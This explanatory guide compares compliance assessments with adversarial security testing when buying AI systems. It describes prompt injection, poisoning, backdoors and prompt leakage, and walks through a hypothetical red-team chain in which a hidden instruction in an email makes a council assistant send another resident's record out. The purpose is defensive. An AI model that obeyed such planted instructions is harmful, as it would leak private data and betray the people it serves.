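# Security testing of AI systems in procurement: scope, depth and methods

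## What is a security test of an AI system, and when in a purchase does it happen?

A security test of an AI system is an authorised attempt to find out whether someone could deliberately make the system cause harm. Companies and public bodies test software they build this way, and they ask for evidence of such tests when they buy chatbots, document-search tools, fraud detectors or agents (programs that let a model choose and carry out actions, such as sending an email). The evidence may come from a compliance assessment, which checks the product against a list of required safeguards (controls), or from adversarial testing, where skilled people try to make the product fail as a real attacker would, choosing their own methods within agreed limits. The buyer is the organisation acquiring the system, the vendor sells it, and the assessor carries out the assessment or test.

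Suppose a city council wants an assistant that reads residents' emails, looks up their records and drafts replies. The vendor has built it around a language model rented from another company, the model's developer. The model is the AI component, the part of the product that depends on training. The AI system is everything the council will run: the model, the vendor's standing instructions to it, the records database, the search tool, the permission to send mail, the screens the clerks use and the servers that run it all.

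Harm can start in any of these parts. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software-security foundation, gives the example of a search tool that fetches documents for a model and returns a passage the user has no right to see. The system has failed even if the model leaves the passage out of its answer, because the data has already crossed a security boundary. A tester who only chats with the model would miss this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that much testing concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the hardware, software, networks, data and people around it.

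### Security, accuracy, bias and harmful content

An AI system has a security problem when a person can make it produce a bad result on purpose. The council's assistant can also fail without an attacker. It has an accuracy problem if it gives a resident the wrong day for bin collection, it is biased if it writes more curtly to people with foreign names, and it has produced harmful content if it insults someone unprovoked. In *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa quote the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency: security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system. Safety, in the same glossary, means that under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

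The border is unclear. Many models are restricted in what they will write, and getting round those restrictions with a cleverly worded request is called a "jailbreak". The harm is bad content, but the user has to defeat a safeguard to get it, so most security testers consider jailbreaks part of their work. How much a buyer should care depends on the setting. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a price. Whether that is a joke or a serious vulnerability (a weakness that a plausible attacker can use to cause harm the buyer would not accept) depends partly on whether the quote binds the dealer.

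### The main weaknesses

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue usually called AI 100-2, sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It covers both predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Real attackers may need only simpler methods. Those who got phishing pages past one commercial detector had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

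Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants data or tampers with the model to make it perform worse in general or to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. Some backdoors survive further training, so a vendor that adapts another company's model can inherit one without knowing.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The injection is direct when the attacker types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the system reads. The council's assistant reads emails from strangers, and one of them could contain an instruction to forward other residents' messages to an outside address.

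Leakage happens when an attacker extracts secrets such as personal details from the training data, the vendor's standing instructions, or documents the system has fetched for the model. This can be easy. Vassilev and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation so far, recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain models and datasets.

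Model extraction, or model theft, means sending a model many queries and using its answers to work out its internal details or build an imitation. The model's owner bears most of the direct loss, but an attacker who knows the internal details can also prepare stronger attacks against the buyer.

AI 100-2 does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, and it leaves attacks on the hosting platform to older cybersecurity catalogues. A buyer who used it as the whole test plan would miss attacks such as the use of a stolen administrator password. AI 100-2 will probably still appear in buyers' paperwork, because NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project on security controls for AI, lists it as a related publication.

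### Kinds of test

The OWASP AI Exchange divides the work into three strategies. Conventional security testing treats the product like any other software and checks, for example, whether a clerk can log in as a colleague or an outsider can reach the database. Model performance validation means running the model on a set of inputs with known right answers and checking that it meets its acceptance criteria. This is mostly quality control, but a drop in the score can also reveal that somebody has poisoned the model. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase will probably not show up unless the phrase is in the set. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model, so the tester would send the council's assistant emails containing hidden instructions.

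Vendors and consultants sell these strategies under other names, and a buyer needs to know what each name normally gets them.

In a vulnerability scan, an automated tool compares software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws. The buyer gets a list, often long, of possible problems that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it yields a number for comparing products. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation, which Wilson (2026) describes, tests capability by having models analyse images from fields such as genomics and public safety, using data that NIST does not intend for training. Other benchmarks test security, such as AgentDojo, which measures how easily planted text in a tool's output can hijack an agent. When NIST called for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described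 consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations, excludes adversarial probing of safeguards from its scope, which suggests that specialists regard it as a separate kind of testing.

In a compliance assessment, the assessor checks whether the required controls exist and operate by reading documents, interviewing staff, examining samples and running predefined tests. The buyer receives a certificate or a report that lists exceptions.

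In a penetration test, testers attack a defined target for a limited time to find weaknesses and prove that they can exploit them. Their report should let an engineer repeat each attack. Before the test starts, the two sides agree on its scope, depth and rules of engagement. The scope defines which components, interfaces, attackers and harms the test covers, and which it leaves out. The depth is how much access, time, skill and freedom the testers get. The rules of engagement are the written limits on what testers may do, when, and to which systems.

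A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as "get one resident's file out of the building", and tries any permitted route to it. The buyer learns whether the team succeeded, how, and ideally whether anyone noticed. In AI, people use "red teaming" for almost any probing of a model. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, define it as a structured effort, often but not always adversarial, to find flaws, including undesirable behaviour. Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, define it as evaluation by a third party. A vendor's own staff can therefore do red teaming under NIST's definition but not under CISA's, so a buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that "we red-teamed the product".

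A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Reports arrive whenever someone finds a flaw, and a month without reports may only mean that nobody looked.

### Why learned behaviour changes testing

Flaws in a trained model are harder to reproduce and correct than flaws in most ordinary software, where a tester can trigger the same flaw again and an engineer can find and fix the faulty lines.

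A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal forty-nine times and a leaked record the fiftieth. Someone who tries that attack once will see nothing wrong 98 times out of 100. For this reason the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to run tests repeatedly and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. Longer conversations add another wrinkle, because a restriction that holds on the first turn may give way by the tenth. (How many attempts are enough is a question for a later section.)

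Repairs are also less certain. No line of code contains the prompt injection, so the vendor retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or puts a filter in front of it. Each of these makes the known attack less likely to work, but a reworded one may still get through. Testers therefore repeat the test after a fix or a change to see whether the weakness is gone, which is called a retest. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, got round 13 defences against evasion by designing attacks for each one, which testers call adaptive attacks. There is also a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Testing can still close off many routes and so raise the effort an attack takes, perhaps beyond what most attackers will spend, and Vassilev and colleagues don't conclude that it is pointless.

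An AI product can change after testing while keeping the same name. The vendor may switch to a newer model or edit its instructions, and the model's developer may update the model without asking the vendor or the buyer. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, also tends to weaken its resistance to attack. A test result therefore applies only to one version, in one configuration, on one date. Even then, it may overstate the product's security, because real attackers can have more time, money or luck than the testers had.

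### Two American statements from 2024

Spring and Bawa argued in 2024 that AI red teaming belongs within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers have practised for over four decades, and does not need a new discipline. They feared that organisations would waste money on parallel testing processes. Conventional software can also endanger lives and behave erratically. In 1986 a timing error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Timing errors come and go unpredictably, and in 2021 the web server NGINX had a flaw that could give an attacker control of the machine through a tiny change in the input.

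This seems right as advice on how to organise the work, and the council's assistant does need its ordinary software tests. It is less convincing on repair, because a timing error may be very hard to find, but engineers who find it can remove it, and nobody yet has an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Spring and Bawa do accept that the older methods need some adapting for AI.

In July 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, addressed a memo to the next administration. The memo, *AI Red Teaming*, called for independent parties to red-team high-risk AI systems before federal agencies acquired them, and again during use. MITRE cautioned that red teaming and repair make a system safer in the areas that the team investigated, but not "safe" in general.

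In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the previous administration's memos on AI use and purchasing, according to PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists pre-deployment testing among the practices now expected for "high-impact" AI. "Pre-deployment testing" is a looser term than MITRE's, and it need not involve outsiders or attacks.

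### Testing evidence through a purchase

The purchasing memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) covers what OECD (2026) calls the full acquisition lifecycle, starting with requirements and market research. Private buyers follow much the same steps with less paperwork. The steps described below are typical, but small purchases skip some of them.

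| Stage | Testing evidence available | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Need: the buyer decides what the product must do | No results yet, but the buyer can write a threat model: what needs protecting, from whom, and by what routes they could attack | Buyer |
| Tender: vendors submit bids | Certificates, benchmark scores, summaries of earlier penetration tests | Vendor; the model's developer for tests of the bare model |
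| Evaluation: the buyer compares bids | Full test reports under a confidentiality agreement; perhaps a few trial attacks on a demonstration account | Vendor for the reports, buyer for its own trials |
| Pilot: a few people use the product | First adversarial test with the buyer's own data, tools and permissions | Whoever commissioned the test; the vendor often has the logs |
| Award: the parties sign | No new results, but written rights to test, to read reports and to demand fixes | Both |
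| Acceptance: the buyer checks what the vendor delivered | Test of the final configuration, and retests of earlier findings | Buyer and its assessor |
| Operation: the product is in daily use | Monitoring, incident reports, bug-bounty reports, repeat tests after changes | Vendor and developer for most logs and change records, buyer for its own incidents |
| Renewal: the buyer stays or leaves | The history of findings and fixes, plus a fresh test of the current version | Buyer, if it kept copies |

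The best evidence tends to arrive late in this sequence. At the tender, nearly all of the evidence describes the vendor's standard product or the developer's bare model. The council's own assistant, with access to the council's records and permission to send its mail, does not exist until the pilot. After the award, the council can test that assistant as much as the contract allows, but it can no longer withhold its signature, which was the easiest way to make the vendor fix something.

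A pilot before the contract award is very useful, provided it resembles the eventual system. Vendors and cautious IT departments like to run pilots on invented records with the email function switched off. This sensibly protects residents, but testers then learn little about whether a hostile email could make the system send out a real record. One solution is to build a separate copy of the system with fake residents and working tools, where testers can carry out an attack in full.

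The council also has no contract with the company that trained the model, only with the vendor. If the vendor has never seen that company's test reports, it cannot provide them when the council asks.

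## What do compliance assessments check, and what does a pass show?

Most of the security evidence vendors attach to a bid comes from compliance assessments. A pass shows that the assessor found the listed controls in place, on certain dates and inside an agreed boundary. It doesn't show that anyone attacked the product unless the list includes an attack, and even then it may show very little about how hard the tester tried.

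### How an assessment runs

The procedure is easiest to follow in the American documents, which are free and unusually detailed. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) lists roughly a thousand controls and optional extensions. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations borrow from it. Its companion volume, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A; Pillitteri, 2022), gives assessors a procedure for each control.

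Suppose the council has its email assistant assessed this way. The council first chooses a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls. NIST offers separate baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. The assistant can read residents' records, so the council might well choose the moderate baseline.

The council then tailors the controls by dropping those that make no sense for the assistant, adding any others it wants, and filling in the many blanks in SP 800-53. For example, the control on audit logs (records of who did what in a system) requires staff to review them at an "organization-defined frequency" for "organization-defined inappropriate or unusual activity". The council could fill those blanks with "daily, for bulk look-ups of residents' files" or with the much weaker "yearly, for anything odd".

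The assessor then examines, interviews and tests. Examining means reading policies, plans, settings and old records. Interviewing means asking administrators and clerks what they actually do, which may differ from the policy. Testing means operating a safeguard and comparing the result with the expected one, for instance by logging in as a parks clerk and confirming that the account cannot open the housing files. The word "test" can mislead a buyer, because the assessor moves on after seeing the expected result, whereas an attacker who is refused access tries something else.

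The assessor can't check everything, so she checks a sample. If the council has 400 staff accounts, she might pick 25 and check that each has a signed approval. Sampling works well for controls that behave the same way every time, but poorly for a prompt injection filter, which may block the one example she tries and miss a reworded version.

In an announcement reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, NIST largely leaves each organisation to decide how extensive and rigorous an assessment should be, based on its own view of the risks. The assessor marks each control "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The gaps go into a plan with dates for fixing them, and a senior official decides whether the system may run in the meantime. A product can therefore complete the assessment and enter use with known gaps, and a buyer who asks only whether it has been assessed won't hear about them.

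### The penetration-testing control

SP 800-53 contains a control for adversarial testing, CA-8. Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing* reproduces the control's single sentence, "Conduct penetration testing", which has blanks for the frequency and for the systems or components to test.

NIST includes CA-8, the penetration testing control, only in its high baseline, so a council that chose the moderate baseline would have to add it separately. FedRAMP, the scheme under which the US government approves cloud services, includes CA-8 at its low, moderate and high levels, according to Cloudaware. Two vendors can therefore both offer a "moderate" assessment when only one of the assessments included a penetration test.

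Under NIST's explanation of the control, quoted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, testers need demonstrable skills and try to duplicate what adversaries do. In the fuller version at Open Security Architecture, a site that reprints the catalogue, organisations match the rules of engagement to the tools and techniques they expect real attackers to use. At the high baseline, the testers must also be independent.

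The assessment procedure covers very little of this. SP 800-53A requires the assessor to determine whether the organisation has set a testing frequency, whether it has named the systems to test, and whether it tests those systems at that frequency. The assessor may read the policy, the plan and the penetration test report, interview the security staff, and look at any mechanisms that support the testing.

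Suppose the assistant's vendor has filled in the blanks in CA-8 with "once a year" and "the customer web portal". In March, a testing firm spends three days on the portal and reports two minor flaws. In June, the assessor reads the report, checks the date and target, and talks to the security manager. She correctly marks CA-8 "satisfied". But nobody has tested the assistant with an email containing a hidden instruction, because the test covered only the portal, which doesn't read email.

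An assessor is free to go further. When NIST announced the draft of SP 800-53A in 2021, it wrote that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". A conscientious assessor would ask why the testers stopped at the portal, but the procedure doesn't require it, and a finding of "satisfied" doesn't show whether the assessor asked. CA-8 also has an optional extension for red-team exercises, which NIST leaves out of all its baselines.

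The simplest remedy is for the buyer to fill in the blanks. The council could set the frequency as "before launch, after every change of model, and once a year" and the target as "the whole assistant, including the inbox, the records search and outgoing mail". The assessor would then have to mark the March test as a gap.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is working on control overlays, which would do this tailoring once for everybody. Each overlay is a set of controls already tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says an overlay's writers can select controls from SP 800-53, modify them, add guidance and fill in the values that SP 800-53 leaves blank. An overlay for AI assistants could therefore set how often an organisation must run penetration tests and on which components.

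No such overlay exists yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The project's name had changed from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A vendor may use either name, but a claim to comply with the overlays can only refer to an outline.

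The plan covers five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The council's assistant is a language model that also looks up records and sends mail, so it would probably need both the assistant overlay and the single-agent one. Even when finished, the overlays will be voluntary for most organisations, and NIST invites them to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

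NIST's Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader and less specific. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, covering the protection of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and criminals' use of AI in attacks. It lists outcomes for organisations to aim for, and nobody certifies against it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the overlays as complementing the profile with more detailed advice on implementation.

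An assessor who needs guidance now can use SAFE-AI, which MITRE published in 2025. It starts from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, and links those attacks to controls in SP 800-53. It also divides the system into environment, AI platform, model and data. This helps assessors who have experience with ordinary software but, as is common, may not know what to ask about training data. However, SAFE-AI is a guide to assessment, and an assessor can work through it without attacking anything.

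### Certificates and reports a vendor can show today

**ISO/IEC 42001** is a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside certification body audits the vendor as an organisation, checking for an AI policy, named people with responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and a process for correcting problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Under the standard, an organisation is expected to verify and validate its AI systems, but it chooses the methods and does not have to do adversarial testing. A vendor could therefore hold the certificate while selling an assistant that follows instructions in any stranger's email, provided it had considered the risk and recorded its decision. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, so buyers have reason to read the scope printed on it.

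**SOC 2** is a report by an accountancy firm on a service company's controls for security and, if the company wishes, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The vendor writes its own controls to meet general criteria and describes the system that the auditors will examine. The criteria list penetration tests as one possible way of evaluating controls but do not require them. They are also not specific to AI, so a report can cover hosting, passwords and software changes but not the model. The accountants give an opinion rather than a pass, and the most useful part for a buyer is usually the list of each test and its exceptions near the back.

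**The AI Controls Matrix**, which the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry non-profit) published in 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 groups. Vendors can complete a self-assessment questionnaire and publish their answers, or pay for outside assurance. The matrix includes penetration testing. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* matches CA-8 to six of the matrix's controls, including some in its groups for vulnerability management and model security. A match means that the subjects overlap, but a test that satisfies one list may not satisfy the other. In a self-assessment, the only evidence that a test took place may be the vendor's own answer.

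The AI security certification from **HITRUST**, an American certification company that began in healthcare, comes closest to what a security-minded buyer would want. A draft manual for it requires security assessments of the AI system, such as AI red teaming and penetration testing. These should take account of threats specific to AI, such as poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers). The vendor must run them at least once a year, and also before deploying a new model or new or heavily modified infrastructure. CA-8, by contrast, leaves the frequency blank. The vendor must then deal with the risks the tests reveal. The requirement applies in every HITRUST assessment that includes the AI security option.

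The weakness is in how the assessor checks it. In the manual's example procedure, the assessor samples security reports and confirms that the assessments happened annually and before new models, that they considered AI threats, and that the vendor treated the risks. The procedure has no criterion for the quality of a test, such as how long the testers had, whether they could see the system's instructions, or whether they adjusted their attacks when a filter stopped them.

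In a hypothetical case, one vendor hires specialists for four weeks, gives them a full copy of the system, and learns of eleven ways to get a resident's file out by email. Another has a junior employee paste 200 old jailbreaks from a public list into the chat window, along with a few requests for training data, and finds nothing. Both now have a dated report that mentions AI threats. The second vendor will have the easier assessment because it has no findings to treat, while the first must show the assessor what it did about all eleven.

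HITRUST goes somewhat further. It scores controls at several levels of maturity, and its example for the "Measured" level includes the specifications of the security assessments and the effectiveness of the countermeasures. An assessor at that level has a reason to ask whether the fixes held. But the measurements in the example come from the vendor's own reviews, tests or audits, and HITRUST's two lighter assessments, e1 and i1, score only whether a control is implemented. A buyer should ask which assessment the vendor took and request the red-team report itself.

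### The European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must have measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, evasion, flaws in the model and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not mention red teaming or penetration tests. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The council's assistant is probably not high-risk as long as it only drafts replies, but it could become so if the council let it decide benefit claims.

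These duties do not apply yet. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Older guidance gives August 2026, but the start was delayed, partly because standards were late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the briefing, they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

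The relevant standard here is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. The May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the security part of Article 15 and gives testing more weight than most of the frameworks above. Its chapter on verification has separate parts on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red-team testing. Other parts cover acceptance criteria and what testers should assume an attacker knows, two of the things missing from HITRUST's sample of reports.

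The draft has limits, some of them deliberate. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow it and still have a badly protected database. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure but must justify the choice in its technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

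The text may also change. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry from CEN and CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to save time. If the comment round on an AI Act standard ends positively, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. So if a national body has found a gap in the testing chapter, the first edition may still contain it. Until the standard is published, a vendor's claim to meet "the EU standard for AI cybersecurity" is premature. The notice on the draft's cover forbids people to call it a European Standard.

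ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on a similar subject, was published in the winter of 2025–26 and grew out of a British code of practice. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems of all kinds. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and the organisation that operates it, which could be the council, must test it again before deployment. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. It is not the harmonised standard, so following it brings no legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

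| Framework | Who checks | Is adversarial testing required? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | In-house or outside assessors | Only if the tailored list includes CA-8 | In use |
| NIST overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | The same assessors, eventually | Undecided | Outline for one use case of five |
| Cyber AI Profile | The organisation itself | No | Preliminary draft issued December 2025 |
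| MITRE SAFE-AI | Assessors using SP 800-53 | Only through controls such as CA-8 | Published 2025, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | No | In use since 2023 |
| SOC 2 | Accountancy firm | No | In use |
| AI Controls Matrix | Vendor or outside auditor | Penetration testing, yes | Published 2025 |
| HITRUST AI security | Approved assessor, then HITRUST | Yes, at least yearly | On offer since late 2024 |
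| ETSI EN 304 223 | Vendor, or whoever the buyer appoints | Security testing, yes; independent testers optional | Published |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mostly the provider | Not by name | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| prEN 18282 | As for Article 15 | The draft has parts on adversarial and red-team testing | Draft |

### The box-checking argument

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that compliance could become a box-ticking exercise. In their account, standards for AI security have multiplied, but practical ways of verifying them have not. Some AI attacks, such as the poisoning of training data, do not fit existing audit procedures, and many others have no reliable testing tool. Assessors therefore check what they can, which is mostly documentation. Vendors learn what assessors look at and improve that, whether or not it makes the product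 harder to attack.

Gekker and colleagues cite the economist Charles Goodhart and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern for the idea, older than AI, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strathern's version is the popular one. This could happen to red-team reports. When nobody required them, a vendor that had one probably worried about attackers, so buyers could treat the report as some evidence of care. Once a certificate depends on having a report, every applicant gets one, and many will get the cheapest. The reports look much as they did before, but having one no longer distinguishes careful vendors from the rest.

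Three of the people making this argument, Gekker, Lahav and Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells the alternative. It provides red teaming, security assessment and auditing to AI laboratories and governments, and Lahav and Nevo are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper. The paper discloses all of this, including that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations. RAND, the research institute where other authors work, gave the disclosure to its independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

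The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the paper's remedy than its diagnosis, because anyone can check that HITRUST's example procedure contains no standard for a good test. But the paper offers little evidence that vendors exploit such gaps in AI. It cites Goodhart and Strathern, draws comparisons with other industries, and relies on the judgement of experts, 14 of whom attended the workshop. It describes this exploitation as a risk and calls for studies of whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents, a question covered in a later section.

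Gekker and colleagues mention the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Written rules failed to prevent any of these, but neither accounting nor nuclear power gave up inspection afterwards. After Enron, the United States created a new body to oversee auditors, and after Three Mile Island, its nuclear regulator moved from checking compliance towards inspecting according to risk. Gekker and colleagues don't want AI security to give up inspection either. They ask for audit protocols that test what a company has actually implemented, and for auditors who don't also sell it advice. Adversarial testing is open to the same abuse, because if buyers start rewarding "no critical findings", vendors will learn to hire testers who don't find any.

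### What compliance is good for

Suppose five vendors bid for the council's contract, and each sends a report from a different penetration tester. The testers had different amounts of time, such as a week or a month, and different targets, such as the model or the website. The council can learn a lot from each report, but it can't use them to rank the vendors. A common list of controls makes comparison easier. For example, the council can see that one bidder keeps no logs of what its assistant sends. The comparison only works if the blanks are filled in the same way for every bidder, which is another reason for the buyer to fill them in.

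Compliance assessments are also cheap for each buyer. A vendor pays for one assessment and shows the result to every customer, while a test of the council's assistant, with the council's records and permissions, is of little use to anybody else. For a small purchase, a certificate may be the only affordable outside check. It may also be better than what the buyer would otherwise do. Gekker and colleagues report a 2025 World Economic Forum finding that only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment.

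Compliance assessments also check routine controls, such as NIST's family of controls on audit logs. Staff must protect the logs from tampering and deletion and make sure that the time stamps agree. Optional extensions include keeping copies on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the first one can't also rewrite the record. A red team trying to steal one resident's file may succeed on the second day and never notice that the vendor deletes its logs after a week. After a real theft, the council would need those logs to find out whose records were taken. Backups and closing former employees' accounts also make dull findings, but a checklist covers them every time, regardless of what interests the testers.

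Finally, compliance assessments are useful to auditors and courts. An auditor can trace a finding to a numbered control and repeat the check. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53. The presumption of conformity under the EU's harmonised standards is similar in spirit. In these cases the law rewards reasonable care, so a vendor that proves it took such care can win in court even though residents' records were stolen.

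## How does a test aimed at serious vulnerabilities work?

The testers start from an outcome the buyer could not accept, such as a stranger obtaining a resident's file, and look for a way to cause it. They will probably notice smaller flaws, but they spend most of their time on weaknesses that get them closer to that outcome.

Penetration testing is older than today's AI products. NIST SP 800-115, a technical guide to security testing published in 2008, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery whenever a successful step reveals a new part of the system. Practitioners also wrote a standard, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which has seven phases. *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications*, published by Astra, a company that sells such tests, lists them as pre-engagement, intelligence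 gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting.

Most of what Astra adds for AI fits inside those phases. Before the test, the two sides establish whether the product learns from users' feedback, because an attacker might then corrupt it gradually. While gathering intelligence, the testers trace where the model's data comes from. In post-exploitation, testers traditionally find out what an intruder could do after getting in, including whether they could stay there. With a model, testers also check whether planted data would survive the next round of training.

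Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that AI testers still need to show, as the older methods do, that a realistic attacker could use a flaw and that the result would matter.

### Objective and threat model

Suppose the council hires two testers during the pilot and gives them a copy of its email assistant with invented residents and working tools. The assistant drafts most replies for a clerk to approve, but it sends short acknowledgements by itself. The council sets one objective, that no outsider can make the assistant send out a resident's record.

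The council could instead have given the tester a list of things to test, such as prompt injection, data leakage and access control. She might then get the assistant to answer an email in rhyme, record that prompt injection is possible, and move on. She would have found a real weakness but not learned whether it endangers anyone.

The tester starts with an outcome that must not happen, such as the assistant leaking a record, and works backwards. To leak a record, the assistant must open it, copy part of it into a message, and send that message to the wrong person. The tester looks for whatever should prevent each step. She can also try routes that bypass the model. For example, if an unprotected settings page lets an outsider redirect the assistant's outgoing mail, the outsider can obtain records without prompt injection.

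The test needs a specific objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the system should be safe" as too general to test. For an assistant that sorts security alerts, they suggest a rule that it must not downgrade or close a serious incident without confirmation from a human analyst.

A specific objective can also be too narrow. The council's objective doesn't cover an attacker who makes the assistant close other people's complaints, so the council probably needs several objectives, and should ask the testers to report anything else serious they find. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals an attacker might have, which could remind the council of any it forgot. The report suggests choosing among them according to the organisation's priorities, tolerance for risk, industry, legal duties and system design.

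The testers then agree a threat model with the council. Their attacker is a member of the public with an email address. He has no council account and can't see the vendor's instructions to the model, but he can send as many emails and attachments as he likes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a threat model for AI should state what an attacker can influence as well as what he can log in to. A stranger's words may reach a model through web pages, file names, complaint forms or log entries, and none of these requires a password. (How strong an attacker to assume, and how much to tell the testers, are matters for a later section.)

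### Reconnaissance and attack hypotheses

Reconnaissance means learning how the system works before attacking it. The testers read the vendor's documentation, send ordinary emails and examine the responses. They map everything between the inbox and the outgoing mail, including which tools the assistant can call and whose permissions it uses.

In our example, the testers notice that the records search runs under one account that can open every resident's file, whoever sent the email. They also notice that the model writes a new sentence in each acknowledgement to summarise the request.

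Neither is a break-in, but together they suggest the hypothesis that an outsider could name another resident, get the assistant to look up that person's file, and receive details from it in the acknowledgement. A good hypothesis includes what the attacker does, how the system is expected to fail, and what the testers would see if they were mistaken. The testers write down several. For example, text in an attachment might escape a filter that checks the body of the email, or something in one resident's message might affect the reply to the next resident. They begin with the attacks that would do the most harm for the least effort.

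### Attempts and chaining

The first attempts fail because the assistant treats the planted instruction as part of the resident's complaint and summarises it. The testers vary the instruction's wording and position, and the assistant eventually opens the other resident's file in some runs. However, it puts the details into a draft, where a clerk would probably notice them.

At this point the two testers could report a moderate flaw, but they continue because no record has left the organisation. They use their map to look for messages that no clerk reads, then try the same attack on one of these, the acknowledgement. This time the details are sent outside the organisation.

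The attack depends on a chain of three weaknesses. The assistant can follow instructions in a stranger's email, its search account can open any file, and free text goes out without human review. The vendor may have judged each one tolerable, but nobody had considered all three together. The vendor knew about prompt injection but relied on the clerk. It gave the search account broad access to save setup work, and it let acknowledgements go out automatically because they only repeated what the sender had written.

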